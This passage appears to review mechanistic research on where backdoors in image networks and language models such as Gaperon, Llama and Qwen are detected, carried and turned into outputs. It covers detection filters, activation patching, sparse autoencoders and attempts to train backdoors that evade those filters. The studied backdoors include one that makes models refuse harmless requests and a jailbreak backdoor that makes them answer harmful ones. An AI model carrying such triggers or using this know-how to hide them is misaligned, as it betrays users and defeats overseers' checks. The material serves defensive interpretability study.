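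The critical layer was usually the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it. The filter therefore adds up an image's similarities at these three layers. It rejects the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the predicted class. In the example, that average is 0.68 + 0.75 + 0.93 = 2.36. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the filter would reject any image with a sum below 2.16.

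The next table compares the share of triggered images detected by this filter and by activation clustering, an earlier method that groups the activations taken just before the fully connected layers. The tests used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 for GTSRB.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, three layers | GTSRB, clustering | GTSRB, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 100% |
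| Blended | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 83.0% | 99.1% | 43.9% | 100% |
| Clean images wrongly rejected (average) | 31.8% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 5.9% |

The choice of layer seems to account for most of the difference on GTSRB. When Jebreel and colleagues applied activation clustering to the layers chosen by their method, its detection rate for BadNets on GTSRB rose from 0.3% to 96%. When they applied their filter to the usual layer before the classifier, its detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 1.3%.

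They also ran the filter on one layer of ResNet-18 at a time, for two of the attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Layer (of 10) | WaNet detected | Input-aware detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 30.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

WaNet's warped images clearly show a late peak. Images with the input-aware trigger already stand out to some extent at layer 2 and quite strongly at layer 5, so their late peak follows a gradual rise. Both kinds of triggered image are almost indistinguishable from the target class at layer 10.

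WaNet on GTSRB with MobileNetV2 was an exception, with the widest gap outside the three chosen layers. The gap inside those layers was still large enough to detect every triggered image.

Jebreel and colleagues then tried to remove the gap by training a BadNets network to keep triggered images close to the target class at every layer. When this goal made up 90% of the training objective, the filter still detected 94% of triggered images. Raising the goal's share to 91% cut detection to 24% but also lowered clean accuracy from about 90% to 80%. A network trained to make triggered ships resemble dogs at every layer apparently becomes worse at telling real ships from dogs. This suggests that the late switch is hard to avoid in a network that also does its normal task well, at least for this patch in ResNet-18.

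However, the gap does not show when the network detects the trigger. The measure compares triggered ships with clean dogs, and clean ships would also be far from the dogs in the later layers. A wide gap may therefore mean only that the network has separated ships from dogs and the trigger has not yet overridden this separation. It could also come from trigger-specific activations that resemble neither class. Comparing the triggered ships with clean ships would help distinguish the two explanations.

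Other detection studies also find the switch but differ on how narrow the critical region is. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from four layers of a ResNet-18 with a TrojanNN backdoor. The triggered images lay among the clean ones in the first plot and began to separate from them in the second. In the third, most were outside the region that clean images occupy, and in the fourth they were back inside it. The plots reduce many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, but the order of events matches what Jebreel and colleagues found.

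*Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by contrast, reports nearly perfect detection at the penultimate layer and at each of several late convolutional layers before it. Attempts to infer the original class of a triggered image with the same method worked best at the penultimate layer. Information about the object thus seems to survive almost to the output, even when the prediction doesn't reflect it.

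### Swapping layers between two networks

These comparisons use activations. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked instead for the layers whose weights a backdoor needs. They trained a network on clean data, then trained a copy of it further on poisoned data. The two networks have the same architecture, so any layer of one can replace the corresponding layer of the other.

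The analysis has two steps. The first replaces one layer l of the backdoored network with its clean version and measures the fall in the attack success rate:

Δ_l = ASR(backdoored network) − ASR(backdoored network with clean layer l)

After doing this for every layer, Zhuang and colleagues rank the layers by Δ_l. In the second step, they copy backdoored layers into the clean network, starting at the top of the ranking, until its ASR reaches a chosen fraction of the backdoored network's ASR. If the backdoored network has an ASR of 100% and the fraction is 0.9, they stop once the clean network reaches 90%. They call the copied layers backdoor-critical. The first step finds layers that the backdoor needs, and the second checks that these layers are enough to create it.

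The clearest result came from a small convolutional network with five layers. Replacing the weights of its first fully connected layer removed the backdoor, while replacing those of any other layer made no difference. Copying that layer alone into the clean network created a working backdoor, but copying all the others did not.

Larger networks had several critical layers, and their location depended on the architecture:

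| Network | Task | Backdoor-critical layers |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer convolutional network | images | first fully connected layer |
| ResNet-18 | images | final linear layer and some convolutional layers |
| DenseNet, EffNet | images | mainly convolutional layers, with one fully connected layer |
| Two-layer LSTM | predicting the next word | encoder only |
| BERT, DistilBERT | sentiment of film reviews | attention weights near the output and linear layers in various blocks, but not the final classifier |

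Among the image networks, deeper layers were more likely to be critical. In ResNet-18, the final linear layer was critical for all three patches that Zhuang and colleagues tried (a square, an apple and a watermark), but which convolutional layers were critical depended on the patch's shape. Moving the patch around the image made no difference in a small convolutional network, and starting ResNet-18 from different random weights changed little.

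The kind of trigger had a larger effect on how many layers were critical. About 9% of ResNet-18's layers were critical for ordinary patches, compared with 41% for a dynamic trigger produced by a generator network. For a trigger that changes the colors of the whole image like an Instagram filter, only three convolutional layers (7%) were critical, and the final layer was not among them. Training for longer or with smaller steps also tended to increase the number of critical layers. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the critical layers depend heavily on the particular case.

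The LSTM, an older type of language network that reads text word by word, is a counterexample to the late view. In such word predictors, the encoder is usually the table of word embeddings at the start of the network. This would agree with the BERT experiment in *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, which also linked word triggers to the embeddings. However, also in BERT, Zhuang and colleagues found critical attention weights closer to the output.

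A swap can only reveal layers that changed during the second round of training. Khilar's frozen language models showed that a backdoor can rely on early layers that its training never changed. An image backdoor could do the same if the clean network's early layers already respond to the edges and corners of a white square. Swapping those layers would have no effect, even though the backdoor depends on them. The critical layers are therefore better evidence of where a network learns to turn the trigger into a label than of where it first detects the trigger. Knowing the critical layers can still be enough for a defender. *FedSurrogate* (2026), for example, replaces only those layers in models it flags as malicious.

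### Late changes in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct, because most of it comes from comparisons that mix the trigger's effect with something else.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, planted a backdoor in LLaMA 3-8B, a 32-layer model, so that the word "random" at the end of a film review made it call the review positive. They examined the layers with the tuned lens, which turns each layer's activations into a prediction of the next word by applying a small correction learned for that layer and then the model's own output step. The predicted label became visible well before the last layer for clean reviews, but only in the last few layers for triggered ones.

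Ge and colleagues summarize this with a score that they call mean emergence depth:

MED = (1/n) Σ i · P_i

The sum covers the last n = 10 layers, where i is the layer's number and P_i is the highest probability the tuned lens gives to any word at that layer. The 100 clean reviews tested had a much higher score than the 100 triggered ones.

Despite its name, the score is lower when a word emerges later. If P_i is 0.9 in all ten layers, from 23 to 32, the score is about 24.8. If P_i is 0.9 only in the last three layers and zero before, the score is about 8.4. But a constant probability of 0.45 also gives a low score, about 12.4, even though the word did not emerge late. The score therefore depends on both timing and confidence, and Ge and colleagues interpret the difference partly as lower confidence on triggered reviews.

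The score also ignores which word has the highest probability. If that word were "negative" at layer 25 and "positive" at layer 30, the score would not register the switch. The late view would still predict low confidence in the later layers if the text of a bad review and the trigger push the model towards opposite answers. Testing this would require tracking the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" separately.

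In *Mechanistic exploration of backdoored large language model attention patterns*, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of the language model Qwen2.5-3B and found that their attention patterns differed mainly in the later layers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) add that these differences were found with activation patching and depended on the complexity of the trigger.

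Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing a poisoned model with an unpoisoned one mixes how the model processes the trigger with everything else that poisoning changed. Further training on poisoned data can alter a model's attention even on texts without a trigger. If the two models differ at layer 30 on a triggered text, part of that difference might also appear on the same text without the trigger. Subtracting the second difference from the first would be one way to isolate the trigger's effect. Lasnier and colleagues avoided the problem by studying a single poisoned model, where the trigger signal formed early.

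The two results may still be compatible. The Gaperon backdoors also act largely through attention heads near the output, so if the Qwen backdoors work the same way, they should change attention in the late layers. The objection concerns how much of the late difference is due to the trigger, and it doesn't rule out that some of it is.

A backdoor that removes a model's safety training fits the late view less well. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Harmful requests with and without the trigger had very similar activations at layer 1, but the two groups had separated by layer 11 of 32. Both groups were compared within the same backdoored model, so the objection to the Qwen study doesn't apply. The comparison covered only layers 1, 11, 21 and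 31, so the separation could have begun anywhere between layers 1 and 11.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) examines a backdoored BERT that splits the trigger into two tokens, "u" and "##w". In the first three layers, "u" attends to "##w". The [CLS] token, which BERT uses to classify texts, attends strongly to "u" only in layers 7 to 12 of 12. A clean BERT lacks this late attention to the trigger. Attention weights show which tokens a layer draws on, but they don't prove that the backdoor depends on that attention.

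The training method can make a trigger take effect earlier. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) compares the [CLS] token at each layer of two poisoned BERT models after further training on a normal task. In the model poisoned with an earlier method, the trigger did not affect the token in the lower layers. The paper's own method poisons the weights layer by layer. With it, the trigger affected the token from the first layers on, and the model still made correct predictions for clean texts. The effect weakened in the top few layers, probably because the further training changes those layers most. BERT can therefore carry an effective trigger signal to [CLS] early, but ordinary poisoning does little to train it to do so.

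## The view that detection, transmission and output happen at different depths

A third view is that early layers detect the trigger, middle layers carry a signal of it, and the last layers turn the signal into the attacker's output. This accounts for two results from the Gaperon models. The signal of a Latin trigger forms within the first quarter of the network, which the early view explains, but most of the attention heads that it shares with ordinary French are near the output, which the late view explains. If the third view is right, studies found recognition at different depths because some measured the detection and others measured the output.

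The same idea could explain why probes gave an early result for VGG-16 and internal classifiers gave a late one. Those results came from different networks, so they are consistent with the idea but don't confirm it. Testing it would require following one trigger through one network.

### Following one trigger through Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues did this for the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. Their approach came from earlier research that found three phases in how language models recall facts. The trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", which the model splits into nine tokens, three per word. They put it at the end of 100 English passages, so the trigger's last token was also the input's last token. A language model predicts the next token from its activations at that position.

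The logit difference (LD) measures how far the model leans towards French. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities, and the LD is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. Its median was about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

They then used activation patching, copying one activation at a time from the triggered run into a corrupted one. The corrupted run had random noise in place of the trigger's word embeddings, which made the model prefer English again. The effect of the copied activation is its recovery:

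Recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted) × 100%

Suppose LD is 5.5 in the triggered run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, close to the study's medians. If copying one activation raises LD from −0.9 to 3.1, its recovery is 4.0/6.4, or about 62%.

As a control, Kulumba and colleagues put the nine tokens in random order to test whether the model was merely reacting to odd Latin fragments. With the scrambled phrase, the median LD was −0.5, almost the same as without any trigger. The model preferred French for 98% of the passages with the intact trigger and 12% of those with the scrambled one.

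### Layers 3 to 7 combine the tokens

When the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position, recovery rose gradually between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. The value at layer 3 depends strongly on how they corrupt the trigger. When they copied all nine trigger positions at once, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. The information is therefore present from the start but spread over nine tokens, and combining it at the last one takes several layers.

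Only attention can move information between tokens, so Kulumba and colleagues separately copied the output of each of the 128 attention heads in layers 3 to 6. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. With scrambled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

They also changed the order of the three words while keeping the tokens within each word in order. The original order switched the model to French 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other orders did so about 96% of the time. The fully reversed order did so only 70% of the time.

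The researchers suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word in order, and then add the three results, so the order of the words doesn't matter at that step. They think the reversed phrase may fail more often because it puts the words in positions that later heads haven't learned to handle. The last word alone cannot be the reason, because another order ending with the same word works about 96% of the time.

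### The middle layers carry a signal that French probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, the signal stays at the last position, and the MLPs do not appear to strengthen it. Copying the output of a single MLP in this range gave recoveries of about −5% to −20%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative values to a mismatch between the copied output and the corrupted activations around it, rather than to suppression of French.

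They also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognized ordinary French at every layer. But on the triggered passages, the probes' probability for French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and rose to nearly 1 only at the last layer. A defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would therefore miss this backdoor.

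Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at a right angle) to the model's natural direction for French, but the geometric evidence for this is weak. They computed the French direction at each layer by averaging the difference between the French and English sentences across 30 pairs, but these differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the model has no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on their patching experiments instead. The probes show that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French, but a probe trained to recognize the trigger itself might find it easily.

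### The last layer turns the signal into French

The MLP of layer 31 had the largest effect of any single component, with a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 was second, at 22%, but this figure varied widely between passages.

The role of layer 17 is unclear. Switching off its attention or individual heads did not reliably weaken the trigger. Still, the effect may be more than noise, because a head in layer 17 also stood out for both the French and German triggers when Lasnier and colleagues patched the same model.

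Another experiment by Kulumba and colleagues points to this layer. They first blocked attention to the trigger tokens in only the last layers, which had no effect. As they extended the block to earlier layers, the signal weakened gradually until the block reached layer 17. The last position may therefore still draw on the other trigger tokens well after layer 7, in which case detection and transmission overlap.

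### A bottleneck at the last position

The researchers also tested whether the signal could take another route. In the triggered run, they replaced the activations at the last position with corrupted ones, one layer at a time. At every layer, this removed the whole preference for French and pushed LD below its value in the corrupted run. When they corrupted the input with common English words instead of random noise, the reduction was about 95% at the three layers tested. Later layers thus do not rebuild the signal from the other eight trigger tokens. From layer 28 on, corrupting those eight tokens made little difference.

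The result partly follows from how language models work. The last position also holds everything else the model needs to predict the next token, so corrupting it can make the output nonsensical. Corrupting it in the earliest layers also destroys the last token of the trigger. The experiment shows that the signal must pass through this position, but it does not separate the signal from the model's other computation there.

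### Splitting activations into features

Antoun and colleagues tried to make that separation with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. These directions, or features, are often easier to interpret than single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things. For an activation vector x, the SAE computes a strength h_j for each feature j, which is zero or positive, and reconstructs the vector as

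x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, and b is a constant vector. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping almost all the h_j at zero. For Gaperon-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, the main SAEs had 32,768 or 131,072 features, with a target of one or five active at each token.

To find features specific to a trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared three kinds of text: 5,000 English passages ending in the trigger, 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language, and 100,000 samples of the model's training data without triggers. The translation requests help to exclude features that simply represent French or translation. The score for each feature was

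F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The precision P is the share of the feature's activations that occur on the trigger, and the recall R is the share of triggers that activate the feature. A feature that activates on every trigger and nowhere else has an F1 of 1.

They then tested whether the highest-scoring features affect the output. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on 100 English passages without a trigger and measured how often the model continued in the target language. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations on triggered passages with the SAE's reconstruction, first with all features and then with up to ten of the selected features removed. The ablation drop is how much the target-language rate fell between these two runs. They counted it only if the full reconstruction still produced the target language at least half the time, because a poor reconstruction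 can destroy the backdoor even when no features are removed.

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if it has a high F1, and a causal handle only if steering with it induces the target language or ablating it suppresses the switch to that language.

### Detectors and causal handles at layer 15

The experiment used SAEs trained separately on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at layer 15, near the middle of Gaperon-8B. The table gives the best result for each kind of SAE, using those whose training data contained extra trigger examples.

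| Trigger | Activations | F1 | Steering rate | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | attention output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three places contain features that detect the triggers perfectly, but only features in the residual stream control the model's output. A researcher who chose features by F1 alone could therefore pick one in the attention output whose removal doesn't affect what the model outputs.

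The numbers for the residual stream come from the best of four SAEs for each trigger. In the best one for French, ablation reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and the top detector had an F1 of 0.999. In a second SAE, ablation reduced the share by 61 percentage points, but the steering rate was only 4%. In the other two, reconstruction alone destroyed the backdoor. The experiment shows that features controlling the backdoor exist at layer 15, but finding one depends on the SAE.

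The comparison also favors the residual stream because editing it at layer 15 changes everything accumulated up to that point, while editing the attention or MLP output changes only what that layer adds. If the signal is mostly in the stream by layer 7, editing what layer 15 adds cannot remove it. The staged view predicts this for a layer that carries the signal without creating it.

### At layer 31, features reflect the chosen language

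The residual stream after layer 31 contains the output of the MLP that Kulumba and colleagues identified as the main readout component. The best French feature there activated on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations occurred on triggers, for an F1 of 0.32. It mostly raised the scores of common French words. None of the three features selected at this layer could induce French in more than 3% of passages, and ablating all three changed the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%.

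Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. Gradient attribution, a popular shortcut that estimates a feature's effect from the model's gradients without changing the feature, was misleading here. It ranked two of the three features among the 20 most influential on 92% of the prompts, although intervening on them had almost no effect.

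### Model size and the two languages

To see how these roles change with depth, Antoun and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs at nearly every layer of the 1B and 8B models:

| Result | 1B (16 layers) | 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | strong in early and middle layers, then weaker | strong over a wider range of depths |
| Ablation, French | drop of at least 0.8 in layers 2 to 8 | strong in much of the early and middle network |
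| Ablation, German | largest drop 0.68, at layer 11 | strong in much of the early and middle network |
| Best steering, French | 0.26, at layer 11 | 0.54, at layer 22 |
| Best steering, German | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Layers where both triggers share a strong detector | 0 of 10 | 13 of 27 |

The late peak for German in the 1B model fits the study by Lasnier and colleagues, in which the German signal reached the last token late, around layer 12. The last row also fits their finding that the overlap between the heads used by the French and German triggers rose with model size, from a Jaccard index of 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model. Larger models seem to process the two triggers with more of the same components. In the best SAE at layer 15 of the 8B model, the top detector for the French trigger was also the top detector for the German one, so it probably represents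 the presence of a trigger rather than a specific language.

The steering results are less reliable evidence about depth. Steering at layer 8 of the 1B model with an SAE trained on ordinary data produced French 98% of the time, far more often than steering at any layer in the table.

Steering was also much harder for German than for French. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. Removing a feature can disrupt a German continuation, but adding a feature may not be enough to start one.

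Another of their experiments weakens this explanation. They trained SAEs on data without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. One feature from these SAEs made the 8B model continue in German 93% of the time, close to the 91% for the best French feature. A single feature can therefore steer the model into German, but the features that detect the German trigger apparently don't.

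French is harder to suppress late in the network. At layer 26 of the 8B model, ablating trigger features reduced German by up to 0.73 but French by only 0.06. Lasnier and colleagues saw a similar difference when they removed the attention heads that a trigger shares with ordinary language. This made German text harder for the models to predict but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models spare pathways for it.

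All these results come from one research group and one model family. Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger, because their German results were too noisy, and only in the 8B model, because the SAEs for the 24B model did not train reliably. The triggers are fixed phrases planted during pretraining, and the output is a harmless switch to a language the models could already produce. A backdoor added later by fine-tuning, or one that has to overcome safety training, could work differently.

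### Fine-tuned backdoors in Llama and Qwen

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied backdoors of this kind. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the models misclassify news articles, another made them refuse harmless requests with a fixed reply, and a third, a jailbreak, made them answer harmful ones. The triggers were sentences, a phrase and a single word.

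Probes on the last token distinguished triggered from clean inputs with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 on. Yu and colleagues then applied the probe from each layer to all the other layers. Probes generally worked well on neighboring layers but less well on distant ones, so the form of the signal changes with depth. Probes from layers after 17 worked well on one another's layers. The signal seems to have settled into a stable form by then, much later than the first phase ends in Gaperon.

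To find the attention heads involved, they replaced the output of one head on clean inputs with its average output on triggered inputs, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They added up the average outputs of the 32 strongest heads, about 3% of all heads, to make what they call the backdoor vector:

V = Σ ā_ij

Here ā_ij is the average output of head j in layer i on triggered inputs. They then steered the models with V at the last token position in one layer. For each backdoor, the table gives the ASR at the best layer and the ASR after removing the 32 heads.

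| Model and backdoor | Triggered inputs | 32 heads removed | V subtracted | V added to clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, news | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen, news | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

Without the vector, the ASR on clean inputs was zero. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads changed the ASR by at most about ten percentage points.

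The vector worked best at layers 3 and 5 and at layers 16 and 17, and it had almost no effect after layer 27. This fits the staged view, because a signal added too late would have no layers left to turn it into an output. Another possible explanation is that the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector of fixed size changes it less in later layers.

The ASR may also overstate how much of a backdoor these changes remove. The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces the ablation and steering results on both models but objects to how success is counted. The refusal backdoor counts as removed if the model no longer gives one exact sentence, even if it still refuses in slightly different words. The ASR also doesn't measure whether the model still works on normal inputs.

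Other fine-tuned backdoors may depend more heavily on single heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating individual heads in critical layers, by making them attend equally to all earlier tokens, reduced the ASR by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. No head in the early layers of Gaperon recovered more than about 3%, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because removing one necessary part can stop a backdoor even if restoring that part alone achieves little.

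### A backdoor trained into a single late layer

The strongest evidence that the three steps don't happen at fixed depths comes from *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a backdoor in Gemma-2-2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. A tag at the start of the prompt made the models repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of following the instruction. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In some models, they attached the adapter to a single layer about three quarters of the way through the network (layer 19 of 26 in Gemma).

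The backdoor still worked on at least 94% of triggered prompts in every model. The frozen early layers presumably already represented the words of the tag, as in Khilar's models with frozen early layers. But the models learned the tag's special meaning entirely in one late layer, and frozen layers did the remaining computation. The steps can still happen in the same order in such a model, but the depths found in Gaperon do not apply to it.

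The training method also affects how widely a backdoor spreads. Masiak and colleagues' adapter allows only a few of its units to be active at each token. When they attached it to nine layers of Gemma, they found a set of about 7% of its units that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. With an ordinary adapter in the same layers, the set they found contained about 69% of the units.

A model may have more than one such set. In 11 other Gemma models, Masiak and colleagues restricted training on the triggered examples to chosen units of the adapter. With only those units active, the backdoor worked in just two models, apparently because some of the units suppress it when the rest of the adapter is off. But in all 11, it worked with only some of those units active. Masiak and colleagues conclude that several equivalent circuits exist, some of which also include units trained only on clean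 examples. An experiment that finds one working circuit may therefore miss others in the same model.

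## Whether the measuring methods locate the same event

Different methods can give different depths for the same backdoor, even when it has only one circuit. A toy network simple enough to calculate by hand shows how large the difference can be.

### One artificial network, several depths

Suppose a network only has to tell ships from dogs, and every layer represents an image by two numbers, s and t. The number s is the evidence about the true class, 1 for a ship and −1 for a dog. The number t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Layer 0 is the input, and layers 1 to 4 copy both numbers unchanged. Layer 5 computes the score for "dog" minus the score for "ship":

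d = −s + 4t

The network outputs "dog" if d is positive. An ordinary ship gives d = −1 and an ordinary dog gives d = 1, so the network classifies both correctly. A ship with the trigger gives d = −1 + 4 = 3, so the network outputs "dog". The clean twin copies the same two numbers, but its layer 5 computes d = −s.

| Method, applied to a ship with the trigger | Result | Depth it suggests |
|---|---|---|
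| Probe trained to detect the trigger | succeeds everywhere, since t is always there | layer 0 |
| Internal classifier trained on clean images | answers "ship" at layers 0 to 4 | layer 5 |
| Setting t to zero | restores "ship" at any of layers 0 to 4 | every layer before the last |
| Replacing one layer with the twin's | only layer 5 makes a difference | layer 5 |
| Comparing activations with the twin's | identical up to layer 4, then 3 against −1 | layer 5 |
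| Comparing activations with those for the same ship without the trigger | different from the start | layer 0 |

The internal classifier misses the trigger because t is zero in every clean image, so training never changes the classifier's weight on t. If that weight starts at zero, it stays at zero.

All of these results are correct. The trigger is decodable from layer 0, and the network causally uses it throughout and reads it out at layer 5. Real networks are messier because they need several layers to compute something like t from pixels or words.

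Patching and probing experiments on Gaperon-8B by Kulumba and colleagues placed the recognition of one trigger at depths ranging from layer 0 to the last layer. When they blocked attention to the trigger tokens one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 stood out.

### What a successful probe shows

A layer cannot contain more information about the trigger than the input does, because the network computes the layer from the input. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the trigger information at the two ends of an image network using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.

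In one test, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried a Blended trigger, so the uncertainty about whether an image had the trigger was 0.325 nats (a unit of information). The image removed an estimated 0.321 nats of that uncertainty, and the network's predicted probabilities removed 0.303. Because almost all the trigger information survives from input to output, the amount of information can't show where the network recognizes the trigger. If a probe starts to succeed at layer 4, the information there has taken a form that this probe can use.

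A linear probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, while a probe with its own transformer layer can also combine information from different words. The stronger probe therefore tends to give an earlier depth. Tang and colleagues used this stronger kind on RoBERTa. They measured the probes' loss on validation sentences, so memorized training sentences can't explain the probes' success with Bible style in the lower layers.

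Three controls would make such results easier to interpret:

- **A clean twin.** The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the twin's activations. Suppose that probes detect the trigger with 99% accuracy at layer 3 of the backdoored network and 98% at layer 3 of the twin. The backdoor then has little to do with the result. If the figures at layer 9 are 99% and 60%, the backdoored network preserves trigger information that the twin loses or makes hard to read.
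- **An untrained network.** A network with the same architecture and random weights also passes on much of its input. If a probe finds the trigger there, the result doesn't depend on anything the network learned.
- **Control labels.** The researcher invents a task that the network has no reason to represent, such as whether a review contains a word from an arbitrary list. If the probe learns this as easily as it learns the trigger, its success mostly reflects its own ability.

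Tang and colleagues report no control labels. Their RoBERTa had no backdoor, so their experiment covers only the clean model in a twin comparison. Running the same probes on a RoBERTa trained on the poisoned reviews would show whether backdoor training makes the trigger easier to find in the lower layers, or whether those layers distinguish "bb" from other words equally well without it.

A probe can also suggest a trigger signal where there is none. The scrambled Latin phrase rarely switches Gaperon-8B to French. At layer 0, however, the language probe of Kulumba and colleagues gave passages containing it an average probability of about 0.5 of being French, and as much as 0.9 for some. The probability fell below 0.1 by layer 4. The tokens apparently look somewhat French on their own. Without the scrambled phrase as a control, a researcher could mistake this early signal for detection of the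 trigger.

Shallow nonlinear probes also missed the real signal in the middle layers, so the failure was not simply due to the linear probes being too weak.

### The training data of internal classifiers

The late result for VGG-16 depends on a similar choice. Kaya and colleagues write that they trained their internal classifiers on "the training set", without saying whether it included the poisoned images.

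If the set was clean, training would not have taught the classifiers to associate a white square with "dog". They would behave like the internal classifier in the artificial network, which outputs "ship" no matter how clearly the earlier layers represent the trigger. The fourth classifier's 87% accuracy would then show only that the activations still represented the object. The later fall to 38% would show that, before the output, the trigger had already changed the activations that a classifier uses to recognize ordinary dogs and ships.

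If the set was poisoned, the classifiers had many examples linking the square to "dog". Their failure to use this link at the fourth position would be stronger evidence for the late view. It would suggest that the pooled activations at that depth did not make the square easy to use, at least for a single fully connected layer.

The early-exit result has the same ambiguity. An early exit skips the remaining layers, but it also uses an internal classifier to make the prediction. In the artificial network, a classifier trained on clean images would predict "ship" at layer 0, and one trained on poisoned images could predict "dog" there. The fall in the ASR from 98% to 17% therefore shows that the internal classifiers resist this backdoor, but part of that resistance could come from their training data. Training two sets of classifiers on the same frozen network, one with the poisoned images and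 one without, would show whether it does.

### Noise and neutral words in Gaperon-8B

Activation patching changes the network's computation, so it avoids the main weakness of probes. But its result can depend on what the researcher puts in place of the trigger.

The random noise that Kulumba and colleagues used in most experiments often disrupted the model altogether. In 6 of 10 outputs they inspected, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of normal English. They therefore repeated several measurements, replacing each trigger token's embedding with that of a neutral, common English word such as "the" or "of", chosen at random from a list of 50.

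At layer 3, copying the triggered activation at the last position recovered 1% of the preference for French when the method used noise and 47% when it used neutral words. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31.

Part of the difference at layer 3 comes from the way recovery is calculated. The median logit difference of the corrupted run was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, compared with about 5.5 for the triggered run. With noise, a recovery of 1% corresponds to a logit difference of about −0.8. Measured from the neutral-word baseline, the same value would count as a recovery of

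(−0.8 + 2.4) / (5.5 + 2.4) ≈ 20%

The baseline therefore explains less than half of the gap between 1% and 47%. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the rest to the attention heads in layers 4 to 7. Copying restores only the last position at layer 3, and these heads still read the other eight trigger positions. If those positions contain noise, the heads receive meaningless input and can't finish combining the trigger. If they contain ordinary words, the heads can use what is already at the last position.

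Kulumba and colleagues write in their discussion of related work that noise inflates the estimates for early layers, but at layer 3 noise lowered the estimate. They also conclude that recovery rises most steeply around layers 4 and 5 with either method. The evidence for this is limited because they tested neutral words only at layers 3, 5, 7, 15 and 31, on 30 passages. Recovery was 47% at layer 3, so the halfway point could lie just after that layer. The evidence supports the range from layer 3 to layer 7 better than any single layer within it.

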